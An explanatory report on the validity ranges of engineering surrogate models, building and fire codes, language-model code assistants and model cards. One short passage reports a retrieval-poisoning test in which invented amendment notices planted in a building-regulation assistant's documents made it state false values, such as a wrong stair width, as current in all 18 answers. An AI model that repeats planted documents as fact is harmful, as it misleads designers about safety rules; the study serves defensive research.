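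Chen and colleagues tested the effect of size, another part of shape, on models of fluid seeping through a porous material. They trained the models on domains of three by three blocks and tested them on domains of up to 16 by 16. On the largest domains, three models that process the whole domain at once had errors of 59% to 90%. Their own model, which predicts each small region and then combines the results, had an error of about 13%, up from 10% on domains of four by four. This makes physical sense because each region of a large domain resembles the small ones in training, and only the connections between regions are new. How fast error grows therefore depends on the model as well as the problem.

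### A robot that became easier to predict

Frieden, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots*, found that a model's accuracy can improve outside its training range. These robots, which surgeons can use to reach through narrow spaces, have a thin, flexible backbone that four tendons bend by pulling along its length. The researchers trained four models on 80,000 simulated designs, varying the tension and path of the tendons and the backbone's length, radius and stiffness. They then tested the models on designs in which every input exceeded its training maximum, first by up to 5% and eventually by up to 20%.

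Inside the range, the models were about 90% accurate. When inputs were up to 5% outside it, accuracy rose, in some cases to 97%. Frieden and colleagues explain that larger values for some inputs make the backbone stiffer, so it moves less and its shape is easier to predict. Resistance to bending depends on the material's stiffness multiplied by the fourth power of the radius, so a backbone at the top of both ranges resists bending about 7.5 times as much as one in the middle. The test may also have been easy because every tension was just above its maximum. The four tendons therefore pulled almost equally, and a robot with evenly spaced tendons bends only when they pull unequally.

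Beyond that first step, accuracy fell and the ranking of the models changed. The most accurate model inside the range became the least accurate at around 20% outside it, while the accuracy of a simpler version levelled off, making that version the best. A developer who had tested only up to 5% outside the range might have concluded that the models extrapolate well. The tests also left out backbones thinner or softer than those in the training data. These would bend more and probably be harder to predict.

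### New materials

The robot study varied only one material property, Young's modulus, the measure of stiffness in Euler's formula. The training values ranged from 15.5 to 45.5 GPa, and the tests went up to 20% above that maximum. Steel's modulus is about 210 GPa, more than four times the training maximum. Frieden and colleagues shifted the modulus together with all the other inputs, so their results don't isolate its effect.

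Changing the material often changes more than the stiffness. Steel and aluminium both spring back after small loads, but they yield at different stresses, and rubber and fibre composites follow different stress-strain laws from metals. A surrogate that takes only the modulus as input cannot represent those differences.

The error can be large even when only stiffness matters. The invented column surrogate from the first section was trained only on steel columns, so its developer might not have included the material as an input. At a slenderness of 120, Euler's formula gives a buckling stress of 144 MPa for steel and 48 MPa for aluminium, whose modulus is about 70 GPa. Without that input, the surrogate would return roughly 144 MPa for both, which is three times too high for aluminium. Declaring the slenderness range, however carefully, would not prevent this error. The developer has to name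 the material and test any other material before adding it to the envelope.

### New buildings and new climates

Architects use energy models to estimate how much heating and cooling a building will need. In *ArchEGraph*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the simulation program EnergyPlus to build a dataset of 5,481 office designs with weather from 64 cities. They used it to compare two kinds of shift between training and testing. In the first, they trained models on buildings generated by a parametric program and tested them on buildings students had designed by hand, all in Chicago's weather. In the second, they kept the same 150 buildings and tested the models in new climate regions.

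The table shows the average error for three of their six models, on a normalised scale. "Weather only" uses no information about the building. F2S and F2S-GPS both represent the building as a network of rooms and surfaces, but F2S-GPS uses a more flexible method to pass information between them.

| Model | Generated buildings | Student designs | Validation climates | New climate regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
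| Weather only | 0.368 | 0.481 | 0.390 | 0.448 |
| F2S | 0.268 | 0.396 | 0.247 | 0.293 |
| F2S-GPS | 0.289 | 0.454 | 0.169 | 0.189 |

New buildings raised the error of F2S-GPS by 57%, and new climates raised it by 12%. It was the best of the six models in new climates, but on student designs it was the worst of the five that take the building into account. Li and colleagues conclude that new buildings are the harder case, which is probably right for this dataset, but the climate test was easier in two ways. Every building in it was also in the training data, and the validation cases used for comparison also came from weather files outside the training set, so the validation error may already include some of the error that a new climate adds.

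Li and colleagues also kept the walls, insulation, glazing and working hours the same in both tests, so their results do not show how accurate such a model would be for a house, or for an office with different glass.

Dai, Nweye and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a foundational thermal model for residential buildings*, found that models of indoor temperature transferred well between quite different climates. They trained the models on simulations of 247 homes in Texas, California and Vermont to predict the temperature one time step ahead. Models trained only on Texan homes had typical errors of 0.48 to 0.55 °C in the other two states. A model trained on homes from all three states had errors of 0.30 °C in Texas, 0.48 °C in California and 0.29 °C in Vermont. Training only on Texan homes therefore reduced accuracy, at least in Vermont, but the models were still usable for many purposes.

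The model's design helps explain this. It predicts the change in temperature rather than the temperature itself, and a given amount of heat has a fairly similar effect on similar homes wherever they are. By contrast, a general forecasting model with 200 million parameters, trained on a wide variety of other data, was off by 2 to 3 °C without further training. The task is also easier than a full energy forecast, because the model receives the true temperature history at each step, so its errors can't build up.

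However, models trained in California did worse elsewhere than those trained in Texas or Vermont. Dai and colleagues suggest that California's mild weather exposes a model to fewer kinds of thermal behaviour. An ordinary measure of the distance between two climates can't reflect this asymmetry, because the distance from Texas to California is the same as from California to Texas. Training on more homes didn't always improve transfer either, as the model trained on 32 Texan homes did worse than those trained on fewer, possibly because it had begun to memorise particular buildings.

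Their results also show that a narrow test can make a model look more accurate than it is. On familiar heating and cooling patterns, the model trained on one Texan home had an error of 0.08 °C when tested on that home, and the model trained on 32 homes had an error of 0.28 °C when tested on all 32. An error figure is hard to interpret unless the developer also states how varied the test cases were.

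### A fairer way to measure the loss

The robot study doesn't settle whether a model that does well on new designs has generalised or the new designs are just easy. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *No Epoch Like the Present*, a study of climate emulators, which are learned substitutes for computationally intensive parts of climate models. They trained each emulator on one season and tested it on the other three, then divided its error in each new season by the error of an emulator trained on that season. If a winter emulator has an error of 3 in summer and a summer emulator has an error of 2, the ratio is 1.5. A season that is easy to predict lowers both errors, so it doesn't make the winter emulator look better than it is.

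With seven model designs, four regions, four seasons and three random starting points, this gave 336 trained models and 1,008 tests on unfamiliar seasons. The researchers measured the shift between two seasons with the energy distance:

D = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

X and X′ are independent samples from one season, Y and Y′ are samples from the other, and E is an average. The distance is zero if the two seasons have the same distribution, and it grows as samples differ more between seasons than within them. The error ratio generally rose with this distance in every region and for every model design.

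For some outputs, error did not rise with distance, apparently because the overall measure of distance hid what mattered for them. Two seasons may differ greatly in temperature, for example, while an output depends mainly on humidity. In other cases the ratio was below 1, meaning that a model trained on another season's data predicted a season better than one trained on that season's own data. These exceptions do little to weaken the case that emulators are fragile, but they matter a good deal to a toolmaker who wants to estimate a particular design's error from its distance.

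Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also tested a simple physical model of radiation with 38 adjustable parameters. It lost less accuracy in new seasons than any of the neural networks, but it was the least accurate in the season it was fitted to. A set of smaller networks, each handling one physical situation such as clear or cloudy sky, fell between the physical model and the other networks. Engineers who expect to work on unusual designs may reasonably prefer a model that is less accurate to begin with but loses less accuracy in new conditions.

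### Weather files that go out of date

The climate at a building's site also changes over the building's life. Li and colleagues used typical meteorological year files, as most energy modellers do. Each file contains 8,760 hours of weather data, assembled from past records to represent a location's normal conditions.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues compared the global atmosphere of 1979–1988 with later periods up to 2025, using temperature, rainfall, water vapour and a measure of air pressure. The evidence of a shift grew stronger with each period. This suggests that an old weather file will tend to represent current weather less and less well, although these global averages don't show how out of date any one city's file is.

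Modest warming can cause a large increase in cooling load. Energy modellers often combine how far and for how long the temperature exceeds 18 °C into a single total, and Li and colleagues found that this total correlates strongly with annual cooling load across the cities they studied. An hour at 24 °C adds 6 to the total and an hour at 26 °C adds 8, so 2 degrees of warming would increase the total by a third for a summer spent entirely at 24 °C.

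A solver such as EnergyPlus can simulate a hotter year because its equations for heat flow still apply, so its user mainly has to find a suitable weather file. A surrogate given a weather file for the 2050s may be less accurate, because the hotter year can lie outside its training range. Training on many cities should help, because Berlin's future summers may resemble those of warmer cities today. But those cities are mostly further south, where the sun is higher, so the combination of heat and sunlight could still be missing from the training data.

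Developers can get some idea of the risk before the climate changes. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained up to 200 small networks to predict monthly rainfall, once on cooler seasons and once on the years 1979–1988. In three of four regions, the networks that did better in warmer seasons also tended to do better in 2019–2025. In the fourth, the climate had probably changed too little to separate good networks from bad ones. The result may not carry over to cooling loads, but developers of building tools could run the same comparison on their own data. The declared envelope should in any case include the years the weather data cover.

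### Measuring the error for each condition

Most of these studies compare surrogates with solvers, so they measure only the first of the two gaps in a surrogate's answer. Wang, Duplessis and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling the error structure in Urban Building Energy Models*, instead compared a physics-based simulation with the measured heat that 15 groups of apartment buildings in Blagnac, France, drew from a district heating network in 2021. They paired many different weeks, using one week in each pair to adjust the simulation and the other to check it, which gave 32,301 comparisons. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts the simulation's error from conditions such as the weather and the variability of the heating demand, with an uncertainty for each prediction.

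The simulation's error was closely related to how much demand varied and to the week's maximum temperature. This is more useful than a single accuracy figure because an engineer can look up the error expected in their own conditions. However, the error predictions were less reliable for groups of buildings left out of the fitting. Adding comparisons did little to improve the predictions for those groups, and using more conditions widened the gap in reliability between familiar and unfamiliar buildings. The 32,301 comparisons came from only 15 groups of buildings, and adding more weeks from the same buildings is much less useful than adding different buildings.

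A list of training data would not have revealed most of the results above, such as that Transolver works on new motors but fails on new slabs, or that F2S-GPS loses more accuracy on student designs than on new climates. Error usually grows with distance from the training data, but the rate differs so much between conditions that a developer has to measure it for each one. For example, the developer of a wind tool could train one model with steep sites and another without them, then test both on the same held-back steep sites. The difference would show how quickly accuracy falls as slopes go beyond the training range. The developer could then repeat this for building height, street width and wind speed.

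Even a complete set of such tests would vary only one condition at a time. ArchEGraph tested the student designs only in Chicago and the new climates only with familiar buildings, so neither test covers an unusual design in an unfamiliar climate.

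## Design codes as a condition of validity

Design codes set rules that a building has to satisfy, such as the minimum width of an escape stair or the maximum lighting power of an office. Governments and contracts impose these rules, which vary by jurisdiction and edition. Unlike a new climate or material, a new edition does not change how a building behaves, but it can change whether the design complies.

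Standard 90.1, an energy standard from the American engineering society ASHRAE, is a simple example. Its 2007 edition allowed offices 1.0 watt of lighting per square foot, and its 2010 edition allowed 0.9. An office of 10,000 square feet with 9,500 watts of lighting passes under the first and fails under the second. In 2013 the U.S. Department of Energy listed both editions among those supported by *COMcheck*, its software for checking buildings against energy codes, so the result depended on which edition the user selected. A state can also abandon its own code. According to *What's New in COMcheck™*, release notes from 2008, the Massachusetts code would end in March 2009, and users there would then have to meet a national model code.

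A design can perform well and still fail a code, as the office might. Compliance also doesn't guarantee good performance. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (2025) describes the technical requirements in Canada's national building code as a minimum acceptable level of performance. A building that barely meets all of them can still be noisy or expensive to heat.

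When a design code changes, the correct answer changes even though the inputs stay the same, whereas the shifts to new slabs or new climates moved the inputs away from the training data. A learned model can therefore give the wrong verdict on a design in the middle of its training range, and no measure of distance from the training data will reveal the error. If the model predicts a physical quantity, such as wind speed, the developer can compare the old prediction with the new limit, but a model that learned to predict "pass" or "fail" directly has to be retrained.

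### One column in two countries

European countries share a set of structural codes, the Eurocodes, but each country can set certain values in a national annex. One of these values affects how strong engineers may assume concrete to be. The 2004 edition of Eurocode 2, which covers concrete structures, defines the design strength as:

f_cd = α_cc f_ck / γ_C

Here f_ck is the strength that about 95% of the concrete should reach, and γ_C is a safety factor, normally 1.5. The coefficient α_cc allows for long-term loading and other effects. Eurocode 2 recommends 1.0, which France uses, but the British annex sets it at 0.85 for bending and axial compression.

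Suppose a short column is 300 mm square and made of concrete with an f_ck of 30 MPa. Four steel bars, each 20 mm across, contribute about 500 kN to its capacity, and the column has to carry a design load of 2,150 kN along its axis. (A full check would also allow for the load being slightly off centre.)

| | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| α_cc | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Design strength of the concrete | 20 MPa | 17 MPa |
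| Capacity of the column | 2,280 kN | 2,010 kN |
| Load ÷ capacity | 94% | 107% |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The column is just as strong in Dover as in Calais, but an engineer needs the national annex to decide whether it complies, even if a surrogate can predict its real strength almost perfectly. The edition matters too, because the 2023 edition of Eurocode 2 replaces α_cc with two other factors. Stating that a tool supports "Eurocode 2" therefore doesn't identify the formula it uses or the values in that formula.

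### Limits inside the codes

Codes also cover a limited range of materials. The 2004 edition of Eurocode 2 recommends a maximum concrete class of C90/105 (a cylinder strength of 90 MPa), though a national annex can set a different maximum. A model trained on tests of stronger concrete might predict that concrete's behaviour well, but the code would give an engineer no basis for using its predictions.

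ASCE 7, the American standard for loads on buildings, restricts its main wind procedures to buildings of regular shape. It excludes buildings prone to vortex shedding, in which swirls of air break away from alternate sides and push the building back and forth. It also excludes sites where the surroundings channel or disturb the wind enough to need special consideration. Engineers must design these buildings using wind tunnel tests or published research. A similar refusal, with a pointer to another method, might have helped ThitipatP with the steep site in Forma. A generative design program that twists a tower to save steel could easily give it a shape that the wind formula used to size it doesn't cover.

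A design code's title sometimes states the limits of its scope. *Automatic Building Code Review* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full name of Standard 90.1 as "Energy Standard for Buildings Except Low-Rise Residential Buildings". Nomic, which sells AI checking of drawings, shortens this to "Energy Standard For Buildings" in *Energy Code*, its list of supported codes. The shorter title leaves out the exception that a designer of small apartment blocks most needs to see.

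### Half of a Dutch standard

A tool may also support only part of a code. NEN 8100, the Dutch standard for wind around buildings, classifies nuisance and danger separately. In *Detailed wind analysis*, on Autodesk's forum, oduijl pointed out that Forma had a single classification that seemed to combine the two, with percentages that differed from the standard's. Oduijl added that two colleagues had also failed to find NEN 8100 used correctly in the program.

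An Autodesk engineer replied that Forma did not fully support the standard and that its documentation said so. The legend for the rapid analysis had misprinted the thresholds as 10% for "walking" and 15% for "uncomfortable" instead of 20% and more than 20%, but the calculations had always used the correct values.

These percentages are the share of hours per year when the average wind speed exceeds 5 metres per second. A street corner at 17% belongs in the "walking" class, but anyone relying on the legend would have called it uncomfortable. Autodesk promised to correct the legend immediately.

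The missing danger classification is a bigger gap. It depends on how often the wind exceeds 15 metres per second, according to NablaFlow's *Accurate and reliable wind analysis*. The standard treats a place as dangerous if this happens more than 0.3% of the time, or about 26 hours a year. Those few hours barely affect the nuisance percentage, so a comfort map cannot replace a danger map.

Autodesk had disclosed the gap, but in a help article that oduijl had apparently not seen. Other wind tools make partial support easier to spot. infrared.city's *AI-Powered Environmental Simulations* lists NEN 8100 Comfort and NEN 8100 Safety as separate criteria. ArchiWind's *Pedestrian Wind Comfort and Safety* marks each national standard as available or not, and notes that only the safety criteria are available from the Israeli standard. Adding a standard doesn't always require new physics, because the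 same simulated wind speeds can be scored in several ways. The British Lawson criteria have three variants, which differ in their threshold speeds and probabilities, according to SimScale's *Lawson wind comfort criteria*.

### Language models as code readers

Once someone has worked out the rules in NEN 8100, a programmer can apply them with a few lines of code. Language models can also be used to interpret the code itself. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, tested 12 models, many of them from 2024 or earlier, on Hong Kong's fire safety code. On 400 multiple-choice questions, the proprietary models scored between 80% and 90%. Architects and fire engineers also rated the written answers of four models, one of them in two modes, and gave average accuracy scores of 57% to 66%. These scores measure the quality of the answers, not the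 share that were correct. An answer that left out critical information still earned 60%, and one with fabricated content earned 30%. The experts rated every model higher for clarity than for accuracy, so a clear answer could mislead a user who cannot check it.

Qiu and colleagues also ran the multiple-choice questions without saying they concerned Hong Kong. Accuracy fell in 12 of the 14 model configurations, by up to about 6 percentage points. One of the written questions covers a rule that differs between jurisdictions. In Hong Kong, exit doors that serve more than 30 people must open in the direction of escape. The International Building Code, the model code behind most American building codes, sets the threshold for a room at 50. An inward-opening door on a restaurant for 40 people would therefore pass under the American rule and fail in Hong Kong.

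A model can also use the right country's code but in an old edition. South Korea split its fire safety code into separate performance and technical codes in 2022. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on earlier text often give obsolete standards, and that search engines often rank the old pages first.

One remedy is to let the language model handle the request and have a conventional program check the result. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, had language-model agents design beams, trusses and frames under Chinese codes. Across 44 cases, the compliance rate was 56.8%. The researchers then added a loop in which a solver and a rule-based checker reported each violation and its size, and the model revised the design up to ten times. Compliance rose to 98.6%, and switching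 to another language model made no detectable difference. The 98.6% covers only the rules in the checker, which include limits on deflection, stress and slenderness, and not everything in the codes.

Wan and colleagues, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, similarly connected a language model to COMcheck. When asked about a 500-square-metre bank under the 2022 edition of Standard 90.1, the model passed the details to COMcheck, which returned a lighting allowance of 3,019 watts. However, the American and metric versions of Standard 90.1 do not always match exactly. A threshold of 25,000 square feet in one is 2,300 square metres in the other, although the exact conversion is 2,323. A building of 2,310 square metres is therefore above the metric threshold but below the American one. The language model converts units directly, so it could put such a building on the wrong side of the threshold.

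### What the commercial tools cover

UpCodes, an American company, sells a code assistant called Copilot. The company's summary of its study, UpCodes (2025), reports that the assistant scored 93% on 43 questions, more than twice the score of the general-purpose AI tools it was compared with (ChatGPT-5, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot). A code expert reviewed each response, and partly correct answers earned half a point.

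The company's description of its coverage is more useful for judging a particular project. UpCodes' *Code accuracy* claims to cover more than 80 jurisdictions and 250,000 local amendments, and says that a newly adopted code becomes the current one on the site when it takes effect. Even if each of the 43 test questions had concerned a different jurisdiction, at least 37 jurisdictions would have gone untested. The current edition is not always the right one, because a project often stays under the rules that applied when its owner sought a permit. Copilot therefore stores a code year for each project.

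Nomic lists four energy codes as supported and ten, including those of California and New York City, as "Coming Soon". The list is clear but gives no edition years. The sample question on the same page is whether a design meets an Arkansas code that is still marked "Coming Soon".

COMcheck has published a more precise list for years. In 2008, *Download COMcheck™ Software* named five editions of Standard 90.1, from 1989 to 2007. By 2013 the list ran from 2004 to 2010, and the software now supports the 2022 edition. New codes go only into the web version, so anyone still using the desktop program has a shorter list. To check a project against such a list, the software compares the project's code, edition and jurisdiction with the entries and stops if there is no match. This check is simple, and its result is yes or no, unlike the distance from a set of training shapes.

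### Amendments, definitions and judgement

A list is only as reliable as the record of amendments behind it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested the effect of gaps in such a record. They asked language models to spot answers that cited a replaced internet technical standard, using the publisher's record of which document replaces which. For 24 such answers, they deleted the replacement from the record. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 when it had only the texts of the old and new documents, but 1 when it also had the incomplete record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. Warning these three models that the record might be incomplete restored most of the detections lost, but also brought back false alarms. Building codes may give different results, but the test suggests that a maker who supplies an amendment list should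 state how complete it is and when it was last updated.

False entries can be just as harmful. In a test described in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), researchers planted three invented amendment notices among the documents used by a building-regulation assistant. The assistant presented the invented values as current in all 18 answers, including an escape stair width of 900 mm instead of 800 mm.

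Even an accurate, up-to-date clause can depend on a definition elsewhere. In South Korea, a "windowless floor" is one whose qualifying openings add up to no more than a thirtieth of the floor area, and this status can trigger requirements for equipment such as sprinklers. Chae and colleagues describe a real enquiry in which the owner asked whether the open-air corridor on a 1,015-square-metre floor counted towards its area. Suppose the floor has 32 square metres of openings and would measure 900 square metres without the corridor. The limit is 33.8 square metres with the corridor and 30 without it, so the floor is windowless only if the corridor counts. The rule on whether to count it is in a decree under a separate building law. On multiple-choice questions of this kind, five models were 79% to 86% accurate when given both documents, but when the second was missing, four of them still answered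 about half the time.

Programmers have long tried to avoid such problems by translating codes into software. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, cite an earlier system that found 98.7% of the violations of one chapter of an American code, though about one in eight of the violations it reported was a false alarm. Such results are harder to get where a clause is ambiguous or relies on unstated knowledge. Programmers had already translated a set of rules from Singapore into scripts, and the script for a single passage contained up to 80 functions. Shi and colleagues trained a model on these scripts, but it produces only an outline that experts must complete.

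Some clauses have no single interpretation. Qiu and colleagues dropped 32 of their 100 written questions from the expert ratings because the raters disagreed strongly, and they note that Hong Kong's Buildings Department may itself give different interpretations. A tool that identifies the right code and edition may still need to refer the user to the local authority about such a clause.

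## Writing the range down in model cards and machine-readable files

Machine learning developers usually describe a model's limits, if at all, in a model card, a short document they publish with the model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed the format because a model can work well on average but badly for some groups of people. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, which an overall accuracy figure would not reveal.

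### The fields of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues propose nine sections for a model card. They wrote mainly about models that classify people or text, but each section has a fairly obvious counterpart for a physical surrogate.

| Section | What the developer should provide | Possible entry for a car surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence | Date of the last retraining |
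| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | Early styling, without crosswinds |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and environments that may affect performance | Body style, solver, air speed |
| Metrics | Measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them | Error in drag |
| Evaluation data | Test data and the reasons for choosing them | Held-back simulations, wind tunnel tests |
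| Training data | The same detail as for the test data, or basic distributions if the data are confidential | Number of cars of each body style |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error for SUVs at 45 m/s |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and possible harms | Use in safety decisions |
| Caveats and recommendations | Missing groups and further tests needed | No cars with roof boxes tested |

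The out-of-scope field in a model card comes closest to declaring the range in which a model is valid. One example from Mitchell and colleagues is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). A user or a program can check a limit like that. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that developers use this field to recommend a more suitable model.

The card should also list the factors likely to matter and those the developer evaluated, and explain any difference. In a sample card for a smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues list skin type, lighting and humidity as relevant, but report results only by age and gender because the test photographs had no labels for the other factors. By the same rule, a wind tool's card would have to name ground slope as a relevant factor even if nobody had tested it.

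The request for combinations of factors comes from a legal case. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid and others sued General Motors for discriminating against Black women, and lost. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory jobs. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so Black women could get neither job. Separate counts by race and by sex could not show this. An engineering card that reports errors separately by body style and by speed can likewise hide large errors for one body style at one speed.

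Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and doubt that standardisation could soon prevent misleading cards.

### How often developers fill in the limits

The largest recent audit suggests that most developers leave out the limitations. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A program that extracts documentation into a standard machine-readable inventory found technical limitations for 16.74% of the models.

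That is close to an older figure from *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), which found a limitations section in 17.4% of 32,111 cards, using data from October 2022. The two audits used different samples and methods, so they don't prove that nothing changed in between, but they give no sign of much improvement. Popular models did better in the earlier audit, where 39% of the top 100 cards had such a section.

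Other audits report much lower or much higher figures, largely because they count different things. For *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) had four people read the cards of 500 models that classify the sentiment of a text, and 96% of the cards had no information on bias, risks and limitations. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found safety-specific fields for 75.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models. They searched for words about subjects such as information security and dangerous weapons, which a card can mention without stating any condition under which the model fails. The number of such words had almost no relation to a model's popularity and depended mostly on who had made the model.

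A filled-in field may also contain very little. Nearly every record in the Erfan audit had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that roughly 60% of 100 cards listed out-of-scope uses, and that developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. Of the limitations sections that Liang and colleagues found, 27.2% discussed limits of the model itself, so about 5% of all cards did.

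The inventories in the Erfan audit listed no intended use for any model, but Erfan and colleagues warn that the extraction program may affect which fields appear. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a smaller study from November, found sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. The lack of intended uses in the audit therefore looks like an error in the program, and the audit's 16.74% figure for limitations may be somewhat low for the same reason.

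These audits also mostly cover language models. Text generation accounts for 84% of the models in the Erfan audit, and none of the audits covers engineering surrogates separately. The audits show what developers do when a form is available but optional.

Writing a model card takes little time. For an experiment on downloads, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 models that had little or no documentation, spending an average of 40 minutes on each. But nobody can report an error on the card if the developer never measured it.

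### One notchback in 500 versions

A detailed model card can still leave gaps. NVIDIA's *DoMINO DrivAerML* (2026) is the card for a surrogate model, released in May, that predicts the pressure and friction on a car's surface and the flow around it. NVIDIA describes the model's structure, inputs, outputs and training data in some detail. The data come from 500 variants of a single notchback, a saloon with a distinct boot, which the dataset's makers stretched and reshaped by computer. NVIDIA lists 436 training files and 48 test cases, but does not explain in the card why the other 16 variants are missing. Their simulations may have crashed, or the reason may be harmless.

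About a fifth of the test cases, or roughly ten cars, count as out of distribution. NVIDIA chose them because they have the lowest and highest drag coefficients in the dataset, and kept them out of training. This is a harder test than a random selection, but it tests the model on extreme drag values for a familiar kind of car, not on an unfamiliar kind of car.

The drag coefficient sums up the forces over the entire body in one number, scaled for speed, air density and frontal area, so very different shapes can have the same coefficient. Suppose the 500 notchbacks had coefficients from 0.24 to 0.32, and an engineer uploads an estate car whose true coefficient is 0.29. The estate's drag is within the dataset's range, but its flow differs from that of the notchbacks. On a notchback, the air can follow the rear window down and reattach to the boot lid, whereas on an estate it breaks away at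 the end of the roof and leaves a taller wake. No variant in the dataset has an estate's rear end, not even those with the highest or lowest drag, because they are all notchbacks with different proportions.

Drag is also an awkward way to define the range, because it is one of the things the engineer wants to find out. A limit on an input, such as "notchbacks only", doesn't have this problem.

The card gives no error figures for the ordinary or extreme test cases. It also gives no air speed, and speed isn't among the model's listed inputs. NVIDIA labels the results on a separate demonstration page with a reference speed of 30 m/s. The card doesn't list out-of-scope uses, and in the main text NVIDIA leaves it to developers to make sure the model suits their industry and use.

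The card refers to four subcards on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security for more detail. NVIDIA's explainability subcard for another model, which reads text from images, has a field called "Technical Limitations & Mitigation", so the company's format has room for physical limits. But an aerodynamicist may not think to look there, because the main card presents the subcards as information on ethical considerations.

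### Six classes of car

NVIDIA gives much more practical guidance for a related product. According to NVIDIA's *DoMINO-Automotive-Aero NIM*, the packaged model was trained on 3,200 simulations of road cars at speeds of 20 to 50 m/s and is a demonstration for early-stage design. For best performance, NVIDIA's *Usability Guide* recommends a vehicle under 6.3 metres long, 2.5 metres wide and 2.2 metres high, and an air speed of 20 to 50 m/s. An engineer can check these limits and see that the 12-metre coach from the discussion of Reynolds numbers is well outside them.

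The guide also rules out crosswinds. This excludes more ordinary driving than it may seem to, because a 5 m/s crosswind changes the direction of the oncoming air by about 9 degrees for a car travelling at 30 m/s.

The solver is another condition. The model imitates RANS simulations, which solve for the average flow and approximate the effect of all turbulence. NVIDIA warns against comparing the model's predictions with data from more detailed methods that compute the larger eddies, such as DrivAerML. Two NVIDIA surrogates therefore share the DoMINO name but imitate different kinds of simulation, and an engineer who switched between them could mistake the effect of a different solver for the effect of a change to the car.

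Most usefully, the guide breaks down the error in drag by class of vehicle, relative to the solver OpenFOAM.

| Class | Error under 5% | Error under 15% | Test cases | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedan | 75.1% | 98.7% | 462 | 332.4 |
| Van | 62.6% | 99.1% | 115 | 217.8 |
| Hatchback | 58.5% | 96.2% | 106 | 200.1 |
| Sports car | 56.0% | 98.2% | 109 | 204.1 |
| Pickup | 50.0% | 96.2% | 130 | 211.3 |
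| SUV | 35.3% | 98.5% | 133 | 347.3 |

This is the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues wanted, with body styles in place of people. NVIDIA calls the errors similar across the classes. That is true for errors under 15% but hardly for errors under 5%, which the model achieves for three-quarters of sedans and about a third of SUVs. The reliability score obscures this difference because it combines the errors with the number of distinct designs in the dataset. SUVs get the highest score despite having the smallest share of errors under 5%. An engineer who needs drag to within 5% should use the column for errors under 5% instead of the score.

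A second table in the guide gives the error by speed. The share of errors under 5% stays between 61.6% and 63.1% from 20 m/s up to 50 m/s. At 50 m/s and above there are only nine cases, and three of them are within 5%. That is too few to draw a firm conclusion, but the result is consistent with the guide's upper limit of 50 m/s.

The guide has no table that combines vehicle class and speed, so an engineer with an SUV at 45 m/s can't find the relevant error. If the SUVs are spread over the speeds like the other cars, about 36 were tested between 40 and 50 m/s. Both published tables would be the same whether the model was within 5% for all 36 or for none of them.

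The guide has other gaps. Its errors are relative to a solver, so they don't measure how far predictions are from wind tunnel or road results. It gives errors for drag but not for lift, which can also be calculated from the model's surface pressures. Its size limits have no minimum. It also has no figures on ranking, although designers often want to know which of two similar cars has less drag, and a surrogate might get that right even when both predictions are 8% too high.

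An engineer also has to find the guide, because NVIDIA's *Overview of DoMINO-Automotive-Aero NIM* calls the model robust and accurate but lists none of these limits. For a narrower product, one sentence can cover most of the training range. *Automotive Aerodynamics Surrogate Modeling using NVIDIA PhysicsNeMo on Mid-Sized SUV GM Dataset* (2026), for example, presents a surrogate trained on 102 variants of mid-sized SUVs at a single speed of 38.89 m/s (140 km/h).

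### Chemicals, roads and aircraft

Chemists have a stricter rule for models that predict a substance's properties, such as its toxicity, from its molecular structure. In 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five principles for validating these models for regulatory use, and the third requires "a defined domain of applicability". Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, a company that submits a prediction in place of a test must show, among other things, that the substance falls within the model's domain.

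The domain can include numeric ranges, but these may not be enough. A classic model predicts how toxic a chemical is to fish from how readily it dissolves in fat, and it works for chemicals that act as simple narcotics. Acrolein's fat solubility is unremarkable, but it reacts directly with living tissue and is many thousands of times more toxic than the model would predict. Chemists therefore also restrict such models by type of molecule or by mechanism. Similarly, the estate car's drag coefficient of 0.29 is ordinary, but the physics behind it has changed.

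Regulators in Europe also use two forms. One describes the model, and the other is filled in for each prediction and records whether that substance was inside the model's domain. A model card corresponds only to the first form. If the surrogate had attached the equivalent of the second form to each result, ThitipatP could have seen whether the steep site in Forma was inside the tool's range.

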